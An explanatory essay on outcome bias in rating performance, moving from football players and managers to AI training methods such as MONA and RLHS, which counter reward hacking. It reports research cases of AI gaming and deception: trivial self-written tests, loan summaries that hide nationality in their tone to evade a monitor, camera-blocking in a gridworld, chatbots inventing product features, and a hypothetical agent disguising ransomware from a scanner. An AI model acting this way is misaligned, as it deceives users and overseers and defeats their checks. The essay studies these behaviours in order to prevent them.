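*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares football (soccer) players whose shots hit the post or crossbar and either went in or bounced away. In The Conversation, Gauriot and Page report that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 did not. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place. The players who scored were no better on average than those who did not, but journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one.

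The journalists' higher ratings for scorers may not be bias, because a match rating may be meant to record what a player contributed, and a goal contributes more than a miss however it came about. Playing time is better evidence of bias, because a coach is choosing who will play well next. Gauriot and Page found that neither better performance after scoring nor better expected performance in the next match explained the effect, as they might have if scoring boosted a player's confidence.

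The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2019), where Page worked, reported that a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. Coaches know less about newcomers, so they should learn more from real evidence about them. They may have been following that rule but mistaking a lucky goal for real evidence.

A penalty shoot-out separates the result from the play more completely because it follows a drawn match. *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance* (Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez, 2019) examined ratings that reporters for the website Goal gave 1,157 players in 43 games. Players whose team won the shoot-out received higher ratings. The difference remained when the researchers left out everyone who took part in the shoot-out, so scoring or saving penalties can't explain it.

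The reporters would have some justification if better teams tended to win shoot-outs, because the result would then be a clue to how well the team had played. Kausel and colleagues rely on research that found no link between shoot-out results and play during the match. *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?* (2025) supports this with data from European club competitions between 2000 and 2025. It finds that stronger teams, as measured by past results, did no better in shoot-outs than weaker ones, although earlier studies had found that they did. Even if the earlier studies are right, the result of a shoot-out would be very weak evidence of how a particular defender had played over the previous two hours.

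### Coaches who rate players and clubs that dismiss managers

Unlike coaches, the reporters had no responsibility for the players they rated. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, studied coaches' own assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. Ferguson describes this as an overreaction to failure, but in the investment experiments success had at least as large an effect as failure.

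Ferguson also found more bias when coaches' ratings drew on less complete objective measures of performance. A coach with less data can reasonably give the result more weight, but that doesn't justify a sharp drop in ratings after a narrow loss, which is weak evidence however little else the coach knows.

Club owners have even more money at stake. *Outcome bias in managerial decisions* (van Ours, 2026) examined managers replaced mid-season in Europe's five major football leagues between 2017 and 2025. Clubs responded more to recent results than to underlying performance. Erasmus School of Economics' *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe's top football leagues* reports that dismissals mostly followed disappointing results, even where measures of underlying performance were strong. One such measure was expected goals, an estimate of how many goals a team would normally score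 from the chances it had.

This evidence is less conclusive than the comparison of shots off the post. Owners can see things that expected goals leave out, such as whether the players still listen to the manager, and a run of bad results may reflect these things. The university's summary also attributes the improvement after a dismissal to chance, so owners who think the dismissal worked may be making the same mistake as Kahneman's flight instructor.

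### Experience and accountability

The coaches and the managers' employers in these studies were professionals, so expertise evidently doesn't eliminate the bias. BYU reports that no coach in the basketball sample was immune to overreacting to close losses. It is harder to tell whether expertise reduces the bias, because none of these field studies gave experts and beginners the same cases to judge. The studies also don't show whether senior physicians judge colleagues' decisions more fairly than junior physicians do.

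In the American football study, coaches of strong teams showed less outcome bias. Skill might explain this, but these coaches could also be just as biased as the others and confident enough that the bias seldom changes what they do. In the model, a coach who is 90% sure of the game plan and has the same k of 1.5 is still 86% sure after a one-point loss, and so keeps the plan.

More experience can go with less accurate ratings. *Optimism and positivity biases in performance appraisal ratings* (2021) compared raters' predictions and memories of young footballers' performance with how the players actually performed over a season. Both the predictions and the memories were too favourable. The error was larger among raters with more experience in the organisation and smaller when raters had more data about the player. This bias differs from outcome bias, but the finding is a reason not to assume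 that long service makes a rater accurate.

The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. Coaches and club owners answer mainly for results, so they have a reason to react to a defeat even if they know it was bad luck. The people who guessed a worker's average purchase were paid for accuracy, and luck affected their guesses much less than it affected the outsiders' deductions. But they were also answering a different question, so the payment may not explain the difference. To test this, researchers would need to ask everyone the same question and vary only whether they are paid for accuracy or have to justify their answers.

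## Rating an AI agent's actions without seeing their results

In the Tilburg investment experiments, some owners set the bonus before learning the result, so the result could not sway them. Developers could similarly have raters score each of an AI agent's actions on its likely results, without showing them the actual results. This kind of rating is called foresight approval.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a detailed case for rating an agent's actions without seeing their results. It proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The paper is concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. Some reward hacks take a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. Others take several actions that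 would achieve nothing separately, such as disabling a sensor and later doing something the sensor would have caught. Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones and long plans can lead to situations no human has seen before. They designed MONA to prevent multi-step hacks even when nobody would notice them.

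### Training on one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s₀ learns to choose the action a₀ that gives the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns little by itself can still score well if it leads to large rewards later. This is how agents learn long plans, including ones nobody anticipated.

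MONA drops everything after the first term and adds a forecast by the rater:

immediate reward(s₀, a₀) + approval(s₀, a₀)

To give approval, the rater looks ahead and estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects, so the approval is "non-myopic". The training is "myopic" because it ignores later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but the training favours only those whose steps make sense to the rater in advance.

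Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. In their diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to rate the action. Under ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the rewards for the current step count, so the agent has an incentive to control those rewards and the state its action directly produces, but nothing later.

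A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by disabling a sensor now to avoid a penalty later. But it could still gain by making an action look better to the rater than it is. The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent might still stumble on a hack in which every step looks good, or pursue goals that it did not get from the reward.

The rater's approval must not depend on the action's observed consequences, because the agent would then have a reason to control those consequences. The rater may read the agent's explanation, consult another AI model, set up a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen) or spend months on research. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the rater has to judge how good an action seems "without checking what actually happens".

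### Three test environments

In the first environment, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

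The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the agent gets 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for writing thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for writing trivial ones. Under MONA, it gets 0.09 for either, so it has no reason to make its tests trivial.

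In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It should ignore nationality, and another model penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. But the researchers built the data so that the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicts the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

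The ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, which let it score well above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicants' nationality did not affect its performance.

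The third environment is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for every box, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' published data, that the ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval it received came from a calculation with perfect foresight. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent behaved as intended less consistently.

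In each of these comparisons, both agents received the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The comparisons therefore support training on one step at a time, but they don't test whether raters should be kept from seeing results.

### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues tested that condition in another experiment with the loan task, comparing two sources of approval for the agent's summaries. Both versions used MONA's one-step training. In one, a language model rated the summary. In the other, a separate model, which the training did not change, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

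In the second arrangement, another model makes the decision, so the agent can't leave a code for itself to read later. Nationality influenced the decisions anyway. The agent quickly learned to write more negative summaries for some nationalities, and the other model responded to the tone. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too.

The theorem did not prevent this because the approval now depended on a later event. The agent's summary affected the other model's decision, and that decision affected the approval, so the agent had an incentive to influence the decision. Approval rose when the decision matched the data, which was enough to reward the use of nationality even if nobody intended to.

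The paper calls this multi-step reward hacking. But in an appendix, it describes a similar strategy, which exploits how an unchanged model makes decisions, as closer to a single-step hack because the agent doesn't need to coordinate with its later self. Either way, approval based on results taught the agent to do what the monitor was supposed to prevent. This is one experiment, on data that made the hack as rewarding as possible, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it would be.

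Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the rater decides on the approval | Result used | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action helps | None | Limits the agent to plans the rater could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | None | Rejects useful actions whose value the rater can't see |
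| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | None | The market may predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves | Simulated or real | The agent may nudge the rater into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Simulated | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Real | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

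They expect the second option to be right in many cases. The loan experiment is an example of the fourth option, with the unchanged model in place of the rater. They leave testing the whole ranking to others.

### How this differs from preventing outcome bias

Hiding results from raters also prevents outcome bias, but Farquhar and colleagues propose it for a different reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, also discusses MONA. Its examples of rater bias include favouring one's own beliefs and disliking risk, but not outcome bias.

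The loan experiment involved no outcome bias, because the approval accurately recorded how well each decision matched the data. In the database example, by contrast, neither agent could influence the collision, so neither could exploit it, but knowing about it could still bias a rater.

Both concerns are reasons to hide the end of a long run from the rater, but they can lead to different advice about whether to show an action's immediate effect. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the MONA researchers recommends showing raters of computer-using agents what happens directly after each action. This seems safe to the researcher and should prevent simple errors, such as approving a click on the wrong link. In the database example, however, the command's immediate effect is the loss of the records, so a rater who saw it would be exposed to outcome bias. MONA's immediate reward could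 be affected by the same luck if it depended on the state of the table.

The advice also differs when developers can repeat an action. Suppose the company replayed the risky command thousands of times on a copy of the database and scored it by the average damage. Both agents would get the same score, regardless of luck in their own runs. But the score would depend on observed consequences, which MONA rules out. An agent could learn to exploit any flaw in how the company measured the damage.

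Luck can still affect training when the rater can't see results, because ordinary training also credits an action with the rewards for later steps. Suppose the rater gives the database command 7 points in both runs. The agent whose command worked then gets 8 points for its next step, while the other gets 5 because it can do little to recover the records. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits the command with 15 points in one run and 12 in the other. MONA credits it with 7 in both because it counts only the command's own rating.

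### Step scores calculated from results

Rating each step differs from rating without seeing the result. Researchers call feedback on each step "process supervision" and feedback on the whole attempt "outcome supervision". Early comparisons of the two used mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that checking final answers was an efficient way to get correct answers, but that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be correct.

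Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the feedback. Feedback on steps worked better than feedback on whole solutions at every amount of data they tried. They caution that the problems they used may exaggerate the main weakness of checking final answers, which is that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that a model trained to predict correct answers is rewarded for endorsing a solution that was right by luck.

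Lightman and colleagues had people check individual steps, which is expensive, and other researchers soon automated the work. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that label steps by Monte Carlo estimation. In a simple version, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. Each step's score is therefore based entirely on results. Farquhar and colleagues name Math-Shepherd's method among those their condition rules out.

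A reward model that scores steps may have learned from results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the kind of reward model from the kind of feedback used to produce its training data. The distinction matters even more for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of an agent's action is less clear-cut than that of a step in a mathematical argument, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

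The same paper describes two alternatives. Some researchers train models to check steps with formal verification tools, which can establish whether a step follows logically. The paper's own method uses a program to check each step against rules about its permitted inputs and outputs. These checks don't need the final result, but they cover only what a program can verify. The risky database command could pass a format check and still be a bad decision.

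### Judges who cannot see later steps

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. Language models judged each step using only what the agent knew at that point. Three experienced data scientists then assessed the errors that the models had flagged.

The data scientists agreed that there was an error at 844 of the 1,131 flagged steps, but accepted the judge's explanation for only 555. One judge model was run at two levels of reasoning effort, and 84% of its flags pointed to a real error at the higher level and 59% at the lower. More reasoning thus made its flags more accurate without any later information. The figures don't show how many errors the judges missed, because the data scientists assessed only the flagged steps.

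Unlike the judges, the data scientists saw the whole run, so outcome bias could return when they assessed the judges' decisions. If a judge flagged a reckless command that happened to work, a data scientist who saw the success might decide the flag was wrong. A developer who trained new judges on these assessments could pass the bias on to them.

Later steps can also be fair evidence. Pisupati and colleagues show a case where a judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step. The agent's next steps can reveal what it was trying to do, which a judge needs to know to assess the decision. The dataset can't show how much the assessments reflect such evidence and how much they reflect luck. Researchers could find out by having some people assess each flag before seeing the rest of the run.

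### Good actions that look bad

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder and only later recognised that it was brilliant. A rater scoring the move before seeing its results would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

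They reply that Go is unusual because its rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that helps to win is a good move. When a reward may be flawed, a strange plan that scores well might be a discovery or a hack, and people can't always tell which. Using MONA means losing some discoveries to avoid hacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the hacks could do.

Raters can approve of a good action without being able to invent it. Shah and colleagues note that programmers often recognise that a test covers an important case even if they would not have thought of writing it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would expect after the action. If the approval equals the future reward that a human expert would expect to earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Both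 proofs assume accurate forecasts, which can be hard to provide, as AlphaGo's move shows.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

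Withholding results from raters also removes evidence about how likely each result was and about anything missing from the log. Raters could still learn the likelihoods from records of earlier runs, if the agent being trained can't influence those records.

### Persuasive explanations

An agent could explain a surprising action, which might help the rater see its value. But training would reward any explanation that won approval, including a misleading one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, and MONA does not prevent it. A rater who never learns the result may never find out that the explanation was false. Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore propose showing raters simulated consequences, to discourage agents from telling people what they want to hear.

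Farquhar and colleagues answer that feedback based on consequences can bring back multi-step hacking, as it did in the loan experiment. They prefer to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as having AI systems help raters find flaws. They also argue that single steps are usually easier to evaluate and can do less damage. In the discussion under the blog post, someone who had worked on MONA adds that it is easier to fool a person about the end result of a task lasting weeks than about one step.

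This isn't true of every task. A company can easily check whether its customer records still exist, but may find it hard to judge the risk of a technical command in advance. Uesato and colleagues generally recommend feedback on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and feedback on the process otherwise.

### When to use MONA

Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when developers can't fully trust either their measure of success or their ability to evaluate the agent's intermediate actions. In January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expect the reasons to use it to become stronger as agents become more capable and their hacks harder to detect.

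They warn against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training. In one scenario, an agent assigned to make money starts sending ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches it. If the training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor favours behaviour it can't detect. They suggest using MONA even for weaker systems if developers can't tolerate a low rate of disguised failures.

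Developers also have to decide how much the agent does between ratings. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that raters can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within one. For the database agents, this could mean rating the proposed command before it runs, while the rater can still ask why the agent hasn't copied the table.

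## Rating an AI system's advice after its results are shown

Foresight approval depends on the rater's prediction of an action's results, and the AI system may be able to influence that prediction. This is a serious weakness when the system gives advice. For example, the quality of a shopping chatbot's recommendation depends on how well the purchase turns out, but customers typically rate the chatbot when the conversation ends, before they have used the product. At that point, most of what they know about the product may have come from the chatbot.

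Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes, by inventing or exaggerating a product's good points and playing down its bad ones. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. The chatbot gives its advice, the customer decides what to buy, and an AI model called the world model simulates what happens next. The rater gives feedback only after this simulation. The researchers simulate the consequences because making people live through the real effects of bad advice would be expensive and sometimes unethical.

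### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as a television having 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) or lacking it. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit a customer in that state of mind can expect if s is true. In simplified notation,

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

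hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the world model assigns to s without the conversation as input. The customer's state of mind affects U in both formulas, because advice is supposed to change what people buy, but it affects the estimate of what the product is like only in the first.

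Suppose a customer must have 8K resolution and none of the three televisions on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest chatbot says that none of them will do, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. A dishonest chatbot says that one of them has 8K, and the customer is 95% convinced and buys it. The values are then

foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

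hindsight value = 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1.

A more convincing lie, which left the customer 99% sure, would raise the foresight value to 0.98. It would not change the hindsight value.

Liang and colleagues say it is acceptable for the world model to be somewhat inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by being persuasive. But a badly wrong world model can still reward false advice. If it gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, the lie would have a hindsight value of 0.2, higher than the honest answer's.

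They also prove a theorem about raters who see only the first N steps of what follows. It compares their preferences with those of a rater who sees everything. The difference in value between two conversations can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and R is the range of possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit falls from 9 when the rater sees no consequences to 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem assumes that the rater values events correctly. It also concerns the events of one particular run, including any luck in them, so it shows that ratings come to track results and not that they come to track decision quality.

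### Shopping, restaurants and courses

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask about the features, while the chatbot could read the full list, where some were marked "not specified". A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, acted as the customer, the rater and the world model. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory one, and 10,000 of these comparisons served as training data.

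In the standard version, the rater judged the conversations without learning any results. With "partial hindsight", the rater also learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", the rater learned everything about the products. Liang and colleagues then measured true utility, which is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

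The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done much better to buy nothing. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight had a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the results were simulated by the chatbot's own model, which was much smaller.

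Two other tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses, had the same structure, with features such as vegan options or a certificate. Training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised true utility. On an unrelated test of recognising made-up answers, the shopping chatbots' accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

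### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one chatbot for one shopping task. They asked it about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who hadn't bought anything got no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

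| | Standard training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

From the first row alone, the chatbots would seem equally good. Among people who used the standard chatbot, the first rating did not reliably correlate with true utility, so it was nearly useless for telling who had received good advice.

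The study used only ten shopping tasks and replies that the chatbots had produced in advance, so it tested a small sample of what each chatbot might say. Still, the RLHS chatbot did consistently better across the ten tasks. The training ratings came from a language model, not from people. In a separate check, the model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten cases tried, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

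Other research supports the claim that people judge advice poorly until they see results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the result after each conversation came to rely on an AI assistant according to its record. Without results, the assistant moved people's confidence towards its own position by 43 to 46 percentage points on average, whatever its record. People could still judge the arguments to some extent, because an assistant with no record yet was more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

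Real users of AI systems show a similar pattern, with one exception. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over personal decisions, received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and often regretted it. The researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases, which partly explains the low approval. The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs. They gave above-average approval, even though some had lost money or ended relationships over those beliefs.

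Experiencing a bad result corrects a user's rating only if the user recognises that the result is bad. A simulation has an advantage over waiting for real consequences because it can show the rater that a belief was false.

### Results that reveal hidden facts

A customer who learns that the television lacks 8K is right to lower the rating, because the chatbot's claim was false when it made it. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 resembles outcome bias, since the same people rated the same conversation lower after a bad result, but the television's resolution was a fact before the chatbot said anything. The chatbot's list often included the resolution, and the customer couldn't see that list, so the result supplied what Baron and Hershey call actor information. The instructions to the simulated customer also give misleading or incorrect information as a reason for the lowest score.

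A follow-up experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the chatbot's list described the required feature of the cheapest product as present, absent or unspecified. When the feature was listed as absent, training on immediate satisfaction raised the share of replies claiming the product had it from 11.8% to 67.9%, and when it was unspecified, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the chatbot's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the chatbot about what was true.

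When the list marks a feature as absent, the result shows that the chatbot's claim contradicted information it already had. The chatbot is guessing if the list does not mention the feature, and luck determines whether it is right.

### Results that reflect chance

In one RLHS example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. One television costs $1,438 and has 8K, and another costs $1,010 but its resolution isn't specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the cheaper one had 8K. If that guess turned out to be right, the customer would get a bargain, and hindsight feedback would reward a claim the chatbot had made up. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which was the better decision whether or not the cheaper one had 8K.

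Luck matters even more if the product can break. Suppose a chatbot recommends a television that meets every requirement and tells customers that 3% of sets fail in the first year. If one customer's set fails and the rater knows this when scoring the advice, the chatbot may lose points for a good recommendation. Suppose another chatbot recommends a model with a 30% failure rate and withholds that figure. Seven in ten of its customers will have no trouble and may rate it highly.

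| The chatbot's advice | Result | What the result reveals | Effect on a rating given afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 8K against its own list | No 8K | The claim was false | Deserved low rating |
| Is accurate, including the 3% risk | The set breaks | Nothing the customer wasn't told | Undeserved low rating |
| Hides a known 30% risk | The set works | Nothing about the hidden risk | Undeserved high rating |
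| Invents 8K where its list is silent | The set has 8K | The guess was right | Undeserved high rating |

Liang and colleagues did not test products that break, so the middle rows are predictions from the experiments on outcome bias. A broken television can still be fair evidence if the rater cannot see what the chatbot knew, just as a failure was fair evidence for the 200 agents. Showing raters the chatbot's list instead of the result would expose the lies without letting luck affect the ratings.

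Results can hide poor work in other tasks too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that issues a correct refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer receives the same reply as if the agent had checked. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When the same model read every step with instructions to check each one, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs. It was much worse at noticing promises that the agent had invented in its reply, so reading the steps does not replace checking what the customer was told.

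In medicine, developers have used real results to write the scoring criteria. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) split hospital records at a chosen moment. A language model with access to the patient's later course wrote a question, a reference answer and a list of weighted criteria. The model in training saw only the earlier part of the record, and its answers were scored on those criteria. The question had to be answerable from the earlier part alone, which keeps some hindsight out of the test.

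Nagar and colleagues wanted records of successful care, so they excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. This selects decisions by their results. A sound decision is excluded if the patient later dies of something unrelated, and a poor one is kept if the patient recovers anyway. Four physicians checked the method. Their check may catch some of the poor decisions, but it cannot restore the sound ones that were excluded.

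Selecting by results works better when the results reflect something lasting about the system. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, ran three copies of an agent at once and each day accepted work only from the copy with the best results so far. In a task about predicting which online posts would become popular, this improved the average score in all six set-ups. Copies that began that task with a poor strategy tended to keep it, so early results were informative about later ones. The researchers did not see this persistence in a task about spotting important news, where scores rose in three set-ups and fell in three.

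### What simulated results can miss

Advice about a career or an investment has consequences over years, which are harder to simulate than a purchase, where the simulation only has to look up whether the product has a certain feature. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that language models predict the next state of a computer well, but that their performance drops quickly when they have to plan a whole procedure. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that agents can exploit a simulator's flaws, and that rare but serious failures are hard to simulate. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations.

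Even an accurate simulation can mislead by showing too little. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot's list showed them on a $950 model and a $770 model. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The result would confirm that the racks adjust, so the customer would have no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The chatbot can steer the customer to a product whose result will look good, even though it can't change what the simulation reveals about a given product.

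Partial hindsight also can't reveal that a chatbot was wrong to tell customers that nothing suits them, because customers who buy nothing don't find out whether a product would have suited them. Oracle hindsight would reveal both errors.

### Misled predictions and misleading results

Foresight approval, as used in MONA, and hindsight feedback both aim to keep a rating from depending on anything the system can manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues hide the result from the rater because they worry that the system will manipulate it, while Liang and colleagues worry about manipulation of the rater's prediction and replace it with a simulated result. They disagree about which kind of manipulation is the larger danger, and the answer depends on the task.

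In the shopping task, customers rely on the chatbot for the facts, so it can easily mislead their predictions. The result is hard to fake, since nothing the chatbot says can change a television's resolution. In the loan task from the MONA experiments, the agent could manipulate the result, because its summary could sway the later decision that determined its approval. With the risky database command, the rater can read everything the agent read, and the result adds only information about luck.

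Neither side's experiments answer the question for the kind of task the other side studied. Farquhar and colleagues found that even very inaccurate approval could train an agent to do well without reward hacking, provided that the training looked ahead a suitable number of steps. But the errors they added to the approval were random, whereas the errors a persuasive chatbot causes all favour the chatbot. RLHS is meant to prevent errors of this second kind.

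The RLHS experiments did not compare hindsight ratings with those of well-informed raters. Foresight approval allows raters to consult other sources before they score an action, but the raters who gave immediate ratings in RLHS had to rely on what the chatbot told them. A rater who could read the product list would know in advance almost everything that the result later reveals, so hindsight should have little advantage. Hindsight would still have an advantage where no such list exists, for example when someone asks whether they would enjoy living in another city.

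### One rating before the result and one after

A compromise is to ask for one rating before the rater learns the result and another afterwards. The result cannot bias the first rating, and the second can reflect a deception the rater hadn't noticed earlier. Liang and colleagues collected both ratings from everyone in their human study, so the procedure is practical. People still changed their minds after giving a first rating, and their ratings of the standard chatbot dropped by more than a point.

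But Liang and colleagues used the two ratings only to compare finished chatbots, not to train one, and no product in the study failed by chance. The study therefore can't show whether training on both ratings would help a system learn honesty without also penalising it for bad luck.

Averaging the two ratings would not achieve this. Suppose one customer gives honest advice 5 points, then 1 point after the television breaks. Another gives a lie 5 points, then 1 point after discovering it. Both pairs average 3, so training a system on the averages would not favor honest advice over the lie.

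The second question should instead ask whether the result revealed that the chatbot had said something false or left out something important that it knew. If so, the developer would use a new rating that accounts for this. Otherwise, the first rating would stand. Raters would need to see the chatbot's list to answer, and hindsight bias could still affect them. For example, someone whose television has broken may decide that the chatbot must have known the television was unreliable. Kneer and Skoczeń found that having people estimate the odds before learning a result did not reliably reduce the result's effect on blame, so answering a question beforehand does not guarantee a fair answer afterward. The list should therefore include failure rates recorded before the purchase.

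To test the compromise, researchers could give some products a defect that the chatbot knows about and let others fail at random. They could then train separate chatbots on the first rating, the second rating, and both combined. The comparison would cover how often each chatbot hides a defect and how often it stops recommending a good product because a few sets broke.

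## Outcome bias in people and models that evaluate AI agents

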